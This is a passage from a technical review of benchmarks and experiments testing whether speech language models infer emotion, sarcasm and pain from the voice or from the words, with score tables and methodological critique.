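Zhang and colleagues' VoxEmo is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 35 corpora in 15 languages, but it covers only two models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Even with the best of the five prompts, both models scored below specialised classifiers on all 30 corpora that allowed a comparison. On eight corpora, neither reached a macro-F1 of 20. However, the specialised classifiers had been trained on recordings from the same corpus, and the two models were given no such training for the test. Audio Flamingo 3 may have had some already, since its published training data includes IEMOCAP and MELD. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen2-Audio's training data.

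Further training on each corpus raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 by 24 points on average, and its macro-F1 on CREMA-D reached 91. Zhang and colleagues trained only the language model and left the audio encoder unchanged. The words in CREMA-D could not have helped the model identify emotions, so the encoder must already have been passing on much of the emotional information.

Scores varied widely between languages. With its best prompt, Qwen2-Audio reached 71 on a German corpus and 59 on a Persian one, but 32 in Bangla and 25 in Thai. The corpora also differ in their labels, speakers and recording conditions, so these scores can't be used to rank the languages. Because of those differences, Qwen2-Audio's scores ranged from 7 to 74 on English corpora alone.

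VoxEmo also includes soft labels for the five corpora that publish individual raters' votes. Zhang and colleagues treated each model's answers to the five prompts as votes from five raters, then compared the distribution of those votes with that of the human raters. They conclude that the models capture how listeners disagree, but their figures give this only limited support. On one MSP-Podcast test set, about 60% of either model's votes would have to change label to match the human distribution. On CREMA-D, the figure was 39% for Qwen2-Audio.

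A model can also score better on some of the measures by not answering. When an answer was unreadable, Zhang and colleagues gave every label the same probability. One of their measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an emotion that raters chose, which equal probabilities avoid. By that measure, Qwen2-Audio did better on all five corpora with the prompt that nearly always failed than with the direct one.

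Bellver-Soler and colleagues got less favourable results when they measured cross-entropy on MSP-Podcast. All six speech language models they tested without further training scored worse than a constant answer that gave each emotion its usual share of the votes. The models' top choices carry some information, but their probabilities poorly predict how a group of listeners would divide their votes among the emotions.

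Results for newer models leave it unclear how good the best systems now are. *Beyond the Transcript* (November 2026) reports scores for Google's Gemma-4 12B and the older Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. On the emotion and paralinguistic questions of MMAU-Pro, a test of audio understanding, Gemma scored 67.2% and Qwen 72.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 61 questions, which would mean the two models differ by three answers. On a task from the earlier MMAU test that involves summarising a speaker's emotional state, Gemma scored 80% and Qwen 25%. None of the benchmarks described here includes results for GPT-Live or Gemini 3.8 Live.

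### Intentions, hidden feelings and reasons

*HPSU*, which Li, Yang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests more than whether a model can name an emotion. Its 16 tasks range from judging the speaker's age to recognizing whether a remark is sarcastic. The test has more than 20,000 items in English and Chinese, mostly from films, television and social media videos. Ten native speakers of each language answered a sample of 300 items and were right 87.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, scored 62.6%, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60.0%.

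These averages include age, gender and accent, so the scores on individual tasks are more informative. The table shows percentage accuracy on five of these tasks. The transcript pipeline uses Whisper to transcribe the clip and GPT-4o to answer.

| Task | Language | Humans | Guessing | Transcript pipeline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best speech language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main emotion | English | 85.4 | 25.2 | 58.1 | 51.4 | 62.7 (Kimi-Audio) |
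| Main emotion | Chinese | 95.5 | 25.1 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 60.1 (Qwen2.5-Omni) |
| All emotions present | English | 81.9 | 5.0 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 72.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| All emotions present | Chinese | 84.5 | 4.5 | 47.2 | 69.0 | 69.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Whether the voice contradicts the feeling | English | 79.0 | 45.8 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 56.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Whether the voice contradicts the feeling | Chinese | 89.6 | 50.6 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 67.2 (SALMONN) |
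| Intention | English | 86.1 | 24.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Intention | Chinese | 91.7 | 26.0 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Underlying meaning | English | 89.4 | 49.9 | 66.4 | 59.1 | 75.6 (Audio Flamingo 3.5) |
| Underlying meaning | Chinese | 95.9 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 63.1 (Audio-Reasoner) |

The pipeline scored within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro on intention in both languages, and beat it on the main emotion in English. A model can therefore score highly on recognising intentions with little or no use of the voice. The comparison isn't perfect, since GPT-4o may reason better about text than the language models inside some of the audio systems.

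Models' results also differed between English and Chinese in ways that people's did not. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 53.0% in English but only 12.5% in Chinese when it had to find all the emotions present, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same in both. Qwen2.5-Omni was better at naming the main emotion in Chinese (60.1%) than in English (49.4%). People did better in Chinese on most tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to clearer recordings, so the clips probably explain some of the models' differences too. The Chinese results on underlying meaning come from only 65 items.

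The measured gap between people and models may be somewhat too large. Li and colleagues kept only items that all three annotators accepted, which removed many of the cases on which people disagree. The labels also drew on video that the models could not see. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the incorrect answer options and judged the answers, which could have raised its own score and narrowed the gap.

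For some tasks, the wrong options were labelled as similar to the right answer, further from it, or opposite to it. When models chose wrongly, they mostly picked a similar option. This supports the view that models with low exact-match scores still have a good deal of partial understanding.

Models were also much easier to mislead than people. Li and colleagues repeated questions with a suggested answer, right or wrong, in the prompt. For the main emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy varied by 76 percentage points between the best and worst wording, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 14. Human accuracy varied by at most three points on any task. If an application tells a model "this caller seems upset", the model could easily repeat that guess.

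*Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (Wang, Sailor and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-Bench, whose questions are meant to require both words and tone. The 2,747 questions, such as why a speaker sounds frustrated, cover 947 YouTube clips. Models answer in their own words, and Llama 3 70B scores each answer from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. The average scores are rescaled to a 100-point scale. On a sample of 27 answers, Llama's scores correlated at 0.71 with those of three people. The benchmark has no human baseline.

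On the combined questions about longer clips, GPT-4o's audio version scored 67.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash 61.8, and Qwen2-Audio 50.9. MERaLiON, a model built partly by the same researchers, scored 59.9. The better of two transcript pipelines scored 56.2, ahead of Qwen2-Audio. It may have done well partly because questions like "Why is the first speaker angry?" state the emotion, so the model only has to find the cause, which is usually in the words.

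To test whether a model simply accepts the emotion named in a question, Wang and colleagues wrote 27 questions that named the wrong one, such as asking why an angry speaker sounded happy. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 17 cases. This is some evidence that it did more than accept the question, but it could have noticed many of the errors from the speaker's words alone, without recognizing the emotion in the voice.

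GPT-4o scored only about 30 on direct questions about emotion, gender and the number of speakers. Wang and colleagues used it through a service that blocks questions about speakers' characteristics, and the judge scores refusals as zero. Li and colleagues left GPT-4o's audio version out of HPSU because it refused most questions. In both cases, anyone who saw only the score would mistake a company's policy for an inability to hear.

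### When the words give the answer away

A pipeline that worked from transcripts scored highest on direct questions about emotion in CP-Bench's shorter clips. The main weakness of these benchmarks is that when the words and the voice convey the same emotion, a high score does not show that the model used the voice.

Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MSP-Podcast and found a macro-F1 of 0.311 with the audio and 0.261 with only the transcript, or 84% of the audio score. Guessing would score roughly 0.1, and after subtracting that from both scores, the model still kept about three quarters of its performance. A model that ignored the voice would therefore get nearly the same score on this benchmark. However, the voice may often have conveyed the same emotion as the words, so we can't conclude that three quarters of the model's correct answers to the audio came from the words.

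Bellver-Soler and colleagues then compared 21 other corpora. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged about 0.55 on the four whose sentences reveal the emotion, and 0.257 on the 17 where guessing from a transcript is no better than chance. Their own system, a small model trained on listeners' votes, fell only from 0.494 to 0.419. The two groups of corpora differ in other ways, but this smaller drop suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain Qwen's result.

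VocalAffectBench makes it harder to infer the emotion from the words by having each speaker perform the same script in several emotions. The words may still help a little. Someone who could tell from the script which three emotions it was written for and guessed among them would be right about a third of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher, at 44.3%, which suggests that it uses the voice, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored lower, at 27.9%.

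## Experiments that set the words against the voice

Experimenters can separate the influence of the voice from that of the words in three ways. They can keep the words neutral, so that only the voice points to an emotion. They can play a wordless sound, such as a laugh or a sigh. Or they can run a conflict test, in which the words suggest one answer and the voice another.

A model that scores above chance on neutral words must have got something from the sound. A conflict test shows whether the words or the voice decide the answer when they disagree, but a model that follows the words every time may still be able to identify the tone when the words don't interfere. Some researchers have concluded too quickly from such results that the model can't detect tone.

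### Neutral words, matching words and no words

Chen and colleagues use all three methods in LISTEN, the benchmark they built from existing corpora and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. It has 7,939 questions about clips that last 3.5 seconds on average, in four conditions:

- Neutral words (3,428 questions): actors read fixed sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions.
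- Matching words (3,155): the words and the voice broadly agree, in clips from IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast, MELD and similar corpora.
- Conflicting words (381): sarcastic lines from MUStARD++.
- No words (975): laughs, sighs and breaths from IEMOCAP.

For clips with words, the model receives the transcript, the audio or both. Five of the models Chen and colleagues tested accept audio. With audio alone, their accuracy on neutral words was 16.5% to 34.9%, compared with the 12.5% that uniform guessing would give.

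Uniform guessing is a poor comparison for a model that answers "neutral" most of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a separate baseline for each model:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips with that label. Suppose a test has four emotions:

| Emotion | Share of clips (q) | Share of answers (p) | p × q |
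|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Sad | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Happy | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

A model that gave answers in these proportions, but at random, would be right 18% of the time. If its real accuracy is 30%, the other 12 points must come from something in the clips. But a program that always answered "angry" would score 40%, so a model can beat its random baseline and still be less accurate than a constant answer.

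The next table gives LISTEN's accuracy percentages, with each model's baseline in brackets.

| Model | Neutral words, audio | Neutral words, audio and transcript | Matching words, audio | Conflicting words, audio | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 (12.8) | 41.7 (12.9) | 37.6 (16.9) | 36.9 (22.5) | 15.7 (9.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (10.7) | 24.6 (11.0) | 30.7 (12.3) | 35.8 (15.5) | 18.0 (12.0) |
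| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 (10.9) | 19.8 (11.8) | 36.6 (14.1) | 38.5 (29.5) | 22.7 (11.4) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 (11.3) | 25.3 (11.8) | 42.4 (15.8) | 37.4 (26.7) | 21.0 (12.6) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 (11.5) | 15.2 (12.1) | 36.0 (15.6) | 36.0 (31.0) | 22.7 (11.5) |
| Always the commonest label | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen" is stronger than the scores on neutral words support. Nearly all of these sentences are spoken in every emotion, so a model that used only the transcript would score close to its baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni scored about three times their baselines. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 fits the description best, scoring five points above its baseline and slightly below what it would get by always giving the same answer.

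Cohen's kappa corrects these scores for guessing, using each model's own baseline as the chance level. It is related to Fleiss' kappa and treats the model and the label as two raters. For both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni, it is about 0.25 whether the words are neutral or match the voice, so these models agreed with the labels about as well without help from the words as with it. The comparison is rough because the neutral sentences are acted and much of the matching speech is not.

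There is better evidence that words can make a model rely less on the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received a transcript of neutral words already in the audio. The questions also changed, from being about the voice to being about the voice and text together, which may explain some of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same changes.

On sarcastic clips, no model did better from the audio than it would have by giving every clip the same label. The models labelled many of these clips "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests that they often detected the sarcasm but couldn't identify the emotion behind it. They did even worse on laughs and sighs. Chen and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models depend on words. However, IEMOCAP's raters had video and context as well as sound, and people who heard only an isolated sigh might also do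 poorly.

### Speakers who describe themselves falsely

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, made the conflict much more explicit. In its benchmark, VoxParadox, speakers make false claims about their own speech. One who sounds sad says "At this moment, I can honestly say I'm happy", and one with falling intonation claims it is rising. The benchmark has 2,000 clips, 200 for each of ten tasks: emotion, age, gender, intonation, pitch, loudness, speed, vocal range, speaker identity and number of speakers.

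To make a clip, Pang and colleagues chose a true attribute and a false one. GPT-4o wrote a script asserting the false one, and a speech synthesiser produced it in a voice with the true one. Whisper had to transcribe the clip without error. For emotion, a classifier also had to recognise the intended tone from the clip played backwards, so that the words would be less likely to influence the result. The model being tested then answered a multiple-choice question whose options included both attributes.

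Across twelve models, answers matched the voice 15% of the time and the words 64% of the time. Most of the example questions have four options and the one about gender has two, so guessing would give slightly more than 25%. A model that heard nothing and guessed would beat the average, which means that the words actively pulled models towards the wrong answer. (One model, SALMONN, often gave answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Without it the averages would be 16% and 68%.)

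Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards to seven of the models. This makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, loudness and timbre. They reversed the answers where the order of sounds mattered. The table shows percentages for six of these models.

| Model | Matched the voice | Matched the words | Matched the voice, emotion task only | Matched the voice, clips reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
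| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4 | 68.5 | 24.5 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.9 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 35.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.0 | 69.6 | 79.0 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.6 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 60.5 | 6.0 | 39.9 |

The improvement on reversed clips is strong evidence against the view that these models can't hear. GPT-4o Audio looked almost deaf when the clips played forwards, and did best of the seven when they played backwards. (Pang and colleagues also trained probes on one model's internal states, and these recovered much of what its answers had missed.)

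Whether a false statement makes a fair test depends on the task. A listener asked how the speaker feels could reasonably give some weight to what the speaker says. There is more reason to trust the speaker's words about gender. When someone with a low voice begins "Being female, I feel empowered", "female" is a sensible answer, and it seems wrong to count it as a failure to hear. A speaker's stated age is also usually better evidence than how old the voice sounds.

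This defence doesn't work for intonation, because people have no special authority over whether their pitch is rising. The twelve models still averaged only 12% on that task. In a check with human listeners, individual answers were right 56% of the time on intonation, 61% on emotion and 81% over all ten tasks. So some clips are hard for people too, but people did far better than the models on both intonation and emotion. The models averaged 11% on emotion, and most of that came from Kimi-Audio, whose score of 79% shows that a speech language model can get these clips right.

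### Telling the model to ignore the words

Telling the model to judge only the voice can make the task less ambiguous. Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) did this with four models in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, instructing them to ignore the meaning of the words. They used 104 sentences written by GPT-4.5, some of which named an emotion, some of which implied one, and the rest of which were neutral. Three speech synthesisers each produced every sentence in an angry, happy, neutral and sad voice, which gave 1,248 clips.

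On sentences that named an emotion, the models matched the voice 25–29% of the time and the words 80–100% of the time. The voice agreed with the words in one clip out of four, so a model that always followed the words would match the voice 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing among four emotions. The high match with the words shows that the models weren't guessing. With one of the synthesisers, Audio Flamingo 3 matched the words every time.

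Corrêa and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure the overall association between the models' answers and the voice, and between their answers and the words. V runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. It is the square root of χ² / (n(k − 1)), where χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if there were no relationship, n is the number of answers and k is the number of emotions. V was 0.65 for the words and 0.08 for the voice, which had a detectable but very small influence.

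The recordings were part of the problem. Listeners identified the intended emotion in 71% of the human recordings that supplied the tone, but in only 39–62% of the synthetic clips, depending on the synthesiser. An emotion classifier scored 46–53%. The voices therefore contained a good deal of usable information, which the models mostly did not use despite the instruction. Two of the four models did noticeably better on neutral sentences, with Audio Flamingo 3 reaching 38–41%.

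Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, reuse these clips and add others in which the words conflict with the background noise or with the speaker's apparent age and gender. They also separate two influences that earlier tests had run together: what the speaker says, and what the user's written prompt says about the speaker. Their test has three levels:

- Level 1: the speaker's words conflict with the sound, and the prompt is neutral.
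- Level 2: the words and the sound agree, but the prompt describes the sound wrongly, for example by calling a happy speaker "very sad and melancholic".
- Level 3: the words conflict with the sound, and the prompt supports the words.

The models give free-form answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, classifies each answer as matching the sound, the misleading text or neither. The table shows the percentage that matched the sound.

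| Model | Emotion, level 1 | Emotion, level 2 | Emotion, level 3 | Age and gender, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1 | 22.2 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 71.1 |
| SALMONN | 9.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 72.8 |

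The level 1 emotion scores are lower than those in Corrêa and colleagues' study partly because Xiong and colleagues left out the clips in which words and voice agree, so a model that always follows the words scores zero instead of 25%. Xiong and colleagues also asked an open question about the emotional tone of the voice, without telling models to ignore the words.

The level 2 results point to a different weakness, a failure to contradict the user, which better hearing alone might not fix. On those clips the words and the voice both support the right answer, so even a transcript would often have given reason to reject the prompt. Yet no model was right on more than 26% of them. GPT-4o Audio shows the problem most clearly. It repeated the error in at least 94.8% of its answers when the prompt named a wrong emotion, but was right 93.6% of the time when the prompt named the correct one, even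 though the speaker's words conflicted with that emotion.

Xiong and colleagues argue that the models perceive the vocal cues but don't rely on them. Their evidence is a sensitivity score, which is often above 60%. To calculate it, they play a model two versions of a sentence, one with a matching voice and one with a conflicting voice, and count how often its answer is right for one and wrong for the other. But a model that only reads transcripts would score 100%, because it would call a cheerfully worded sentence "happy" both times, which is right when the voice matches and wrong when it conflicts. GPT-4o Audio scored 94% on sensitivity at level 1 while matching the voice in 0.4% of its answers. The claim may still be true, but the reversed clips in VoxParadox support it much better.

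People also found the emotion clips difficult. Four annotators choosing from a list of options were right 51.7% of the time and agreed only weakly with one another. They were right on every clip about age and gender, and most of the models also did best on those clips. Models seem to rely on the voice over the words more often when the vocal cue is unmistakable.

Misleading text supplied alongside the audio creates a similar conflict. In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models clips with contradictory text, then removed the text and left the audio unchanged. In 64.1% of cases, the model preferred the answer supported by the text when given both, but switched to the one supported by the audio when given only the audio. The information needed for the right answer had therefore been available to the model in those cases.

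### Sarcasm

In sarcasm, words and delivery conflict naturally, which makes it a useful check on results from synthetic speech. Researchers can also use sarcasm to test whether a model that reacts to the voice is reacting to the right vocal features.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, altered clips from English television and a Mandarin corpus. One version flattened the pitch and loudness but kept the words. Another garbled the words but kept the pitch movement, and a third had both alterations. They used AUROC to measure how well Qwen3-Omni's scores separated sarcastic clips from sincere ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sarcastic clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sincere one, so guessing gives 0.5.

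| Version of the clip | Mandarin | English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.734 | 0.775 |
| Words kept, pitch and loudness flattened | 0.688 | 0.669 |
| Pitch kept, words garbled | 0.549 | 0.370 |
| Both altered | 0.471 | 0.343 |

The English scores below 0.5 mean the model ranked sincere clips as more sarcastic than sarcastic ones, partly because of clip length. Sarcastic clips lasted 5.8 seconds on average and sincere ones 4.5, and Qwen3-Omni gave lower scores to longer stretches of garbled speech. After Sun and colleagues balanced the lengths, the advantage of keeping the words over keeping the pitch fell from 0.299 to 0.135 in English but barely changed in Mandarin, at 0.148. The advantage also remained when a synthesiser reread the words in a neutral voice.

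When the words were garbled, Qwen3-Omni gave clips with their original pitch and loudness higher sarcasm scores than the flattened versions in 75% of the Mandarin cases and 83% of the English ones. But the increase was nearly as large for sincere clips as for sarcastic ones, and the model's yes-or-no answer was still "no" every time. Expressive speech seems to have raised the model's sarcasm scores slightly, regardless of who was speaking or what they meant.

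The voice still helped somewhat when the words were intelligible. In English, flattening the delivery lowered AUROC by 0.106, and most of that drop remained when Sun and colleagues compared clips from the same speaker. Flattening did not fully separate the words from the voice, however. The flattened clips kept their pauses and rhythm, and the Mandarin ones also kept half of their pitch variation because tone distinguishes words in Mandarin.

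In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the vocal features that mislead models. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni English sitcom lines and Mandarin stand-up comedy as transcripts, audio, or both. Adding audio to the transcript increased Qwen3-Omni's false alarms by 9.8% of all clips in English and 8.6% in Mandarin.

In the paper's own figures, audio reduced missed sarcasm by 7.5% of clips in English and 9.7% in Mandarin, although the abstract reports no improvement in detecting real sarcasm. False alarms rose by about as much, so the total number of errors was slightly higher in English and slightly lower in Mandarin. It is more accurate to say that audio made the model more likely to call any clip sarcastic.

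The sincere lines that models wrongly called sarcastic tended to have higher pitch and more pauses. In the English recordings, by contrast, real sarcasm tended to be louder, lower in pitch and longer than sincere speech. To test whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, Chen, Wei and colleagues took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The models then called 34–61% of the English clips and 19–41% of the Mandarin clips sarcastic. The same edits changed 5–17% of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers.

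These percentages probably overstate the effect of pitch and pauses, because the experiment started with clips the models had got right, so almost any edit could only make the results worse. Edits in the opposite direction corrected 30–56% of the false alarms, but the models had got all of those clips wrong, so edits could only improve the results. The paper also cites studies in which changes to pitch and duration led human listeners to hear more sarcasm, so people might make some of the same mistakes. Even so, the result is worrying because hesitant speakers also pause irregularly, and a model could mistake their doubt for sarcasm.

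Sarcasm labels can depend on more than the voice, because raters usually saw the speaker's face. *ProSarc* (2026) reports a human review of the 50 clips on which its specialised audio-only detector was least certain. In 24% of them, recognising the sarcasm required a visual cue.

### Whether these tests are too artificial

Most of the conflict tests use synthetic speech, which human checks show often expresses emotion less clearly than recordings of people, so low scores exaggerate the models' weakness. Unclear voices can't explain why models chose the emotion in the words so consistently, since they would lead to scattered errors. The problem also doesn't apply to LISTEN or the sarcasm studies, which began with human speech. Xiong and colleagues accept that synthetic clips may not capture the variability of real speech, but they needed precise control over each sound.

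A more serious objection is that following the words is often the right policy. Suppose a listener has to decide whether a caller is upset. The words point to the right answer in 80% of calls and the voice in 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 44% of calls (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), and in those calls the words are right 73% of the time. A model that had learned from ordinary speech to follow the words would be behaving sensibly, but it would do badly on a conflict test, where the voice is always right by design.

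The instructions in Corrêa and colleagues' study answer this well. They asked for the tone of voice alone, so the reliability of the words no longer mattered, but the models followed the words anyway. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) reports a related result for written text that contradicts the audio. Models followed the text even when told to trust the audio, and did so far more than when they had to choose between two conflicting texts. So they weren't simply weighing two sources by how reliable each one seemed.

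Psychologists have found that listeners can't fully ignore the words while judging the voice, or the voice while judging the words. In some experiments the voice influences them more, though this varies with the language. A model could reasonably be expected to weigh the two roughly as listeners do, which would earn it less than a perfect score on VoxParadox. Pang and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and recommend reporting it alongside tests on natural speech.

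In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tried to measure how much conflict between words and voice matters in natural speech. They used existing recordings without creating any conflicts. For each clip, they estimated the valence, arousal and dominance of the words with a dictionary of rated words, and those of the voice with an emotion-recognition model. They used the distance between the two estimates as a mismatch score, which correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements. They then checked whether OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 made more errors on clips with a larger mismatch.

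The model made more errors when the words and the voice conflicted, but the effect was modest. When it had both audio and transcript, each additional standard deviation of mismatch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 on a corpus of acted emotional sentences, 1.15 on lines from *Friends* and 1.20 on unscripted online monologues. The model's error rate on *Friends* was 42% with the simpler of two prompts, and multiplying the odds by 1.15 would raise it to about 45%.

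Jing and Laban conclude that the difficulty is in combining words and voice when they conflict. Their evidence is clear only for the acted sentences. On the monologues, mismatch raised the odds of an error by 1.22 when the model had only the transcript, almost the same as with the audio, so those clips were probably harder for some other reason. Results for Qwen2.5-Omni and GLM-4-Voice on the *Friends* lines and the monologues were too uncertain to show an effect. The study therefore gives some support to the objection that failure rates on conflict tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misjudge ordinary speech, although the tests do show what decides a model's answer when the cues differ sharply.

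The age of the models is another reason for caution, although it is not clear that newer ones avoid the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on DEAF's emotion clips. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it may follow instructions more closely and so be easier to mislead with a prompt, but it also did worse at level 1, which has no misleading prompt. In November 2026, *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) reported the same problem in five models asked about background sounds while a speaker described them wrongly. Step-Audio-2-mini, for example, judged the order of two sounds correctly 72.6% of the time without speech and 7.5% of the time when the speaker gave the wrong order. "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen" tested production voice systems, including GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Liberman (2026) discussed it on the blog Language Log in *"Voice AI" is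 really Text AI with a voice overlay*.

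## Where the vocal information is lost inside the model, and whether training recovers it

Several models did better on VoxParadox when the clips played backwards, so their ordinary answers understated what they could hear. To find out what a model does with the sound before it answers, researchers examine its internal states. They can do this only with models that developers have released for download, which excludes GPT-Live and the Gemini models.

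### What a probe can show

To train a probe for tone, a researcher plays labelled clips to a speech language model and copies out the vectors that one layer produces. Each clip yields many vectors, so the researcher usually averages them into one, h. The simplest probe gives each tone k a score:

score of tone k = wₖ · h + bₖ

The probe predicts the tone with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights wₖ and constants bₖ, not the speech language model. The researcher then tests the probe on new clips and repeats the process at other layers to see where accuracy rises and falls.

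A probe should be tested on clips from speakers it wasn't trained on. If one actor supplied most of the sad recordings, a probe could learn to recognise his voice and appear to recognise sadness. Koduru and colleagues trained each probe on three of their four speakers and tested it on the fourth.

A successful probe shows that the layer's output differs between tones in a way a simple formula can detect, but not that the model uses the difference. The probe was trained on labelled examples of this exact task, whereas the language model's training may never have required it to learn the task.

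A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be gone or may be in a form the probe cannot detect. For example, averaging over time hides the order of events, so a probe could miss a pause before the last word. A larger probe can detect more complicated patterns, but a large enough one could learn to recognise emotion from the raw recording, so its success would reveal little about the model.

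To test whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. One method, activation patching, replaces the model's internal state for one clip with its state for another, such as a happy reading in place of a sad one. Another adds the average difference between happy and sad states to the state for a single clip. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) applied both methods at a late layer where the models' answers reflected only part of the information a probe could read, and both shifted the answers in the expected direction. The information therefore had some influence, at least in those models, so "underused" describes it better than "ignored".

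Patching results can also be ambiguous. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of text models, found that a patch could succeed even when it came from a passage expressing a different emotion. It concludes that these patches carried information about whether the passage was emotional, but not which emotion it expressed. Most of the evidence below comes from probes alone, which are better at locating information than at showing whether the model uses it.

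### Pain in the voice

In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Li, Dong and Vesal (2026) of Microsoft traced vocal information about pain from the recording to the model's answer. They used existing recordings in which volunteers held a hand in water at 0–4 °C, or in warm water for comparison. The volunteers rated their pain aloud from 1 to 10 and read out sentences unrelated to pain.

A transcript reveals the pain in a spoken rating but not in a neutral sentence. Because the same people recorded both, a model that succeeds only on the ratings is probably relying on the words. After removing noisy clips, the researchers had 4,658 recordings from 51 speakers, of which 3,802 were neutral sentences and 856 were ratings.

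In September 2026, researchers asked seven models whether each speaker was in pain, counting ratings of 4 or more as pain. In a separate test, the model heard the same person read the same sentence twice and had to choose the clip recorded in pain. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Its last two columns come from a later experiment in which the researchers supplied voice measurements as text.

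| Model | Neutral sentence | Spoken rating | Two clips compared | Two clips plus measurements | Measurements without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-mini | 48.1 | 98.7 | 48.6 | 66.3 | 77.4 |
| gpt-realtime | 49.6 | 98.9 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 99.2 | 40.9 | 71.6 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50.0 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 82.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.8 | 98.8 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
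| Qwen3-Omni | 50.2 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 69.7 | 76.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 68.3 | – |

All seven models were at chance on the neutral sentences. The results were similar when they had to sort pain into mild, moderate and severe. Across both versions of the task, the models scored 87.5% to 99.7% on the spoken ratings.

Most models answered "no pain" to nearly every neutral sentence, but gpt-realtime reported pain in 85.0% of the clips labelled "no pain", compared with 6.3% when it had only the transcripts. Some of those speakers had rated their pain at 2 or 3, so a few of these answers may have been reasonable. But gpt-realtime's balanced accuracy implies that it also reported pain in about 84% of the clips recorded in pain. Hearing a voice made it much more likely to report pain, whether or not the speaker was in pain. In the paired test, it chose the second clip all 208 times.

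Chance-level scores on single clips are weaker evidence of poor hearing than they seem. Li, Dong and Vesal give no human score for detecting pain, and the task may be hard for anyone who doesn't know how the speaker usually sounds. An ordinary classifier using 88 standard measurements of the sound reached only 65.7%, even after the measurements were adjusted for each speaker's usual voice. The paired test and a version with 20 labelled clips from the same speaker gave the models a similar point of reference. Neither raised balanced accuracy by more than six points, which is better evidence that the models weren't using the voice.

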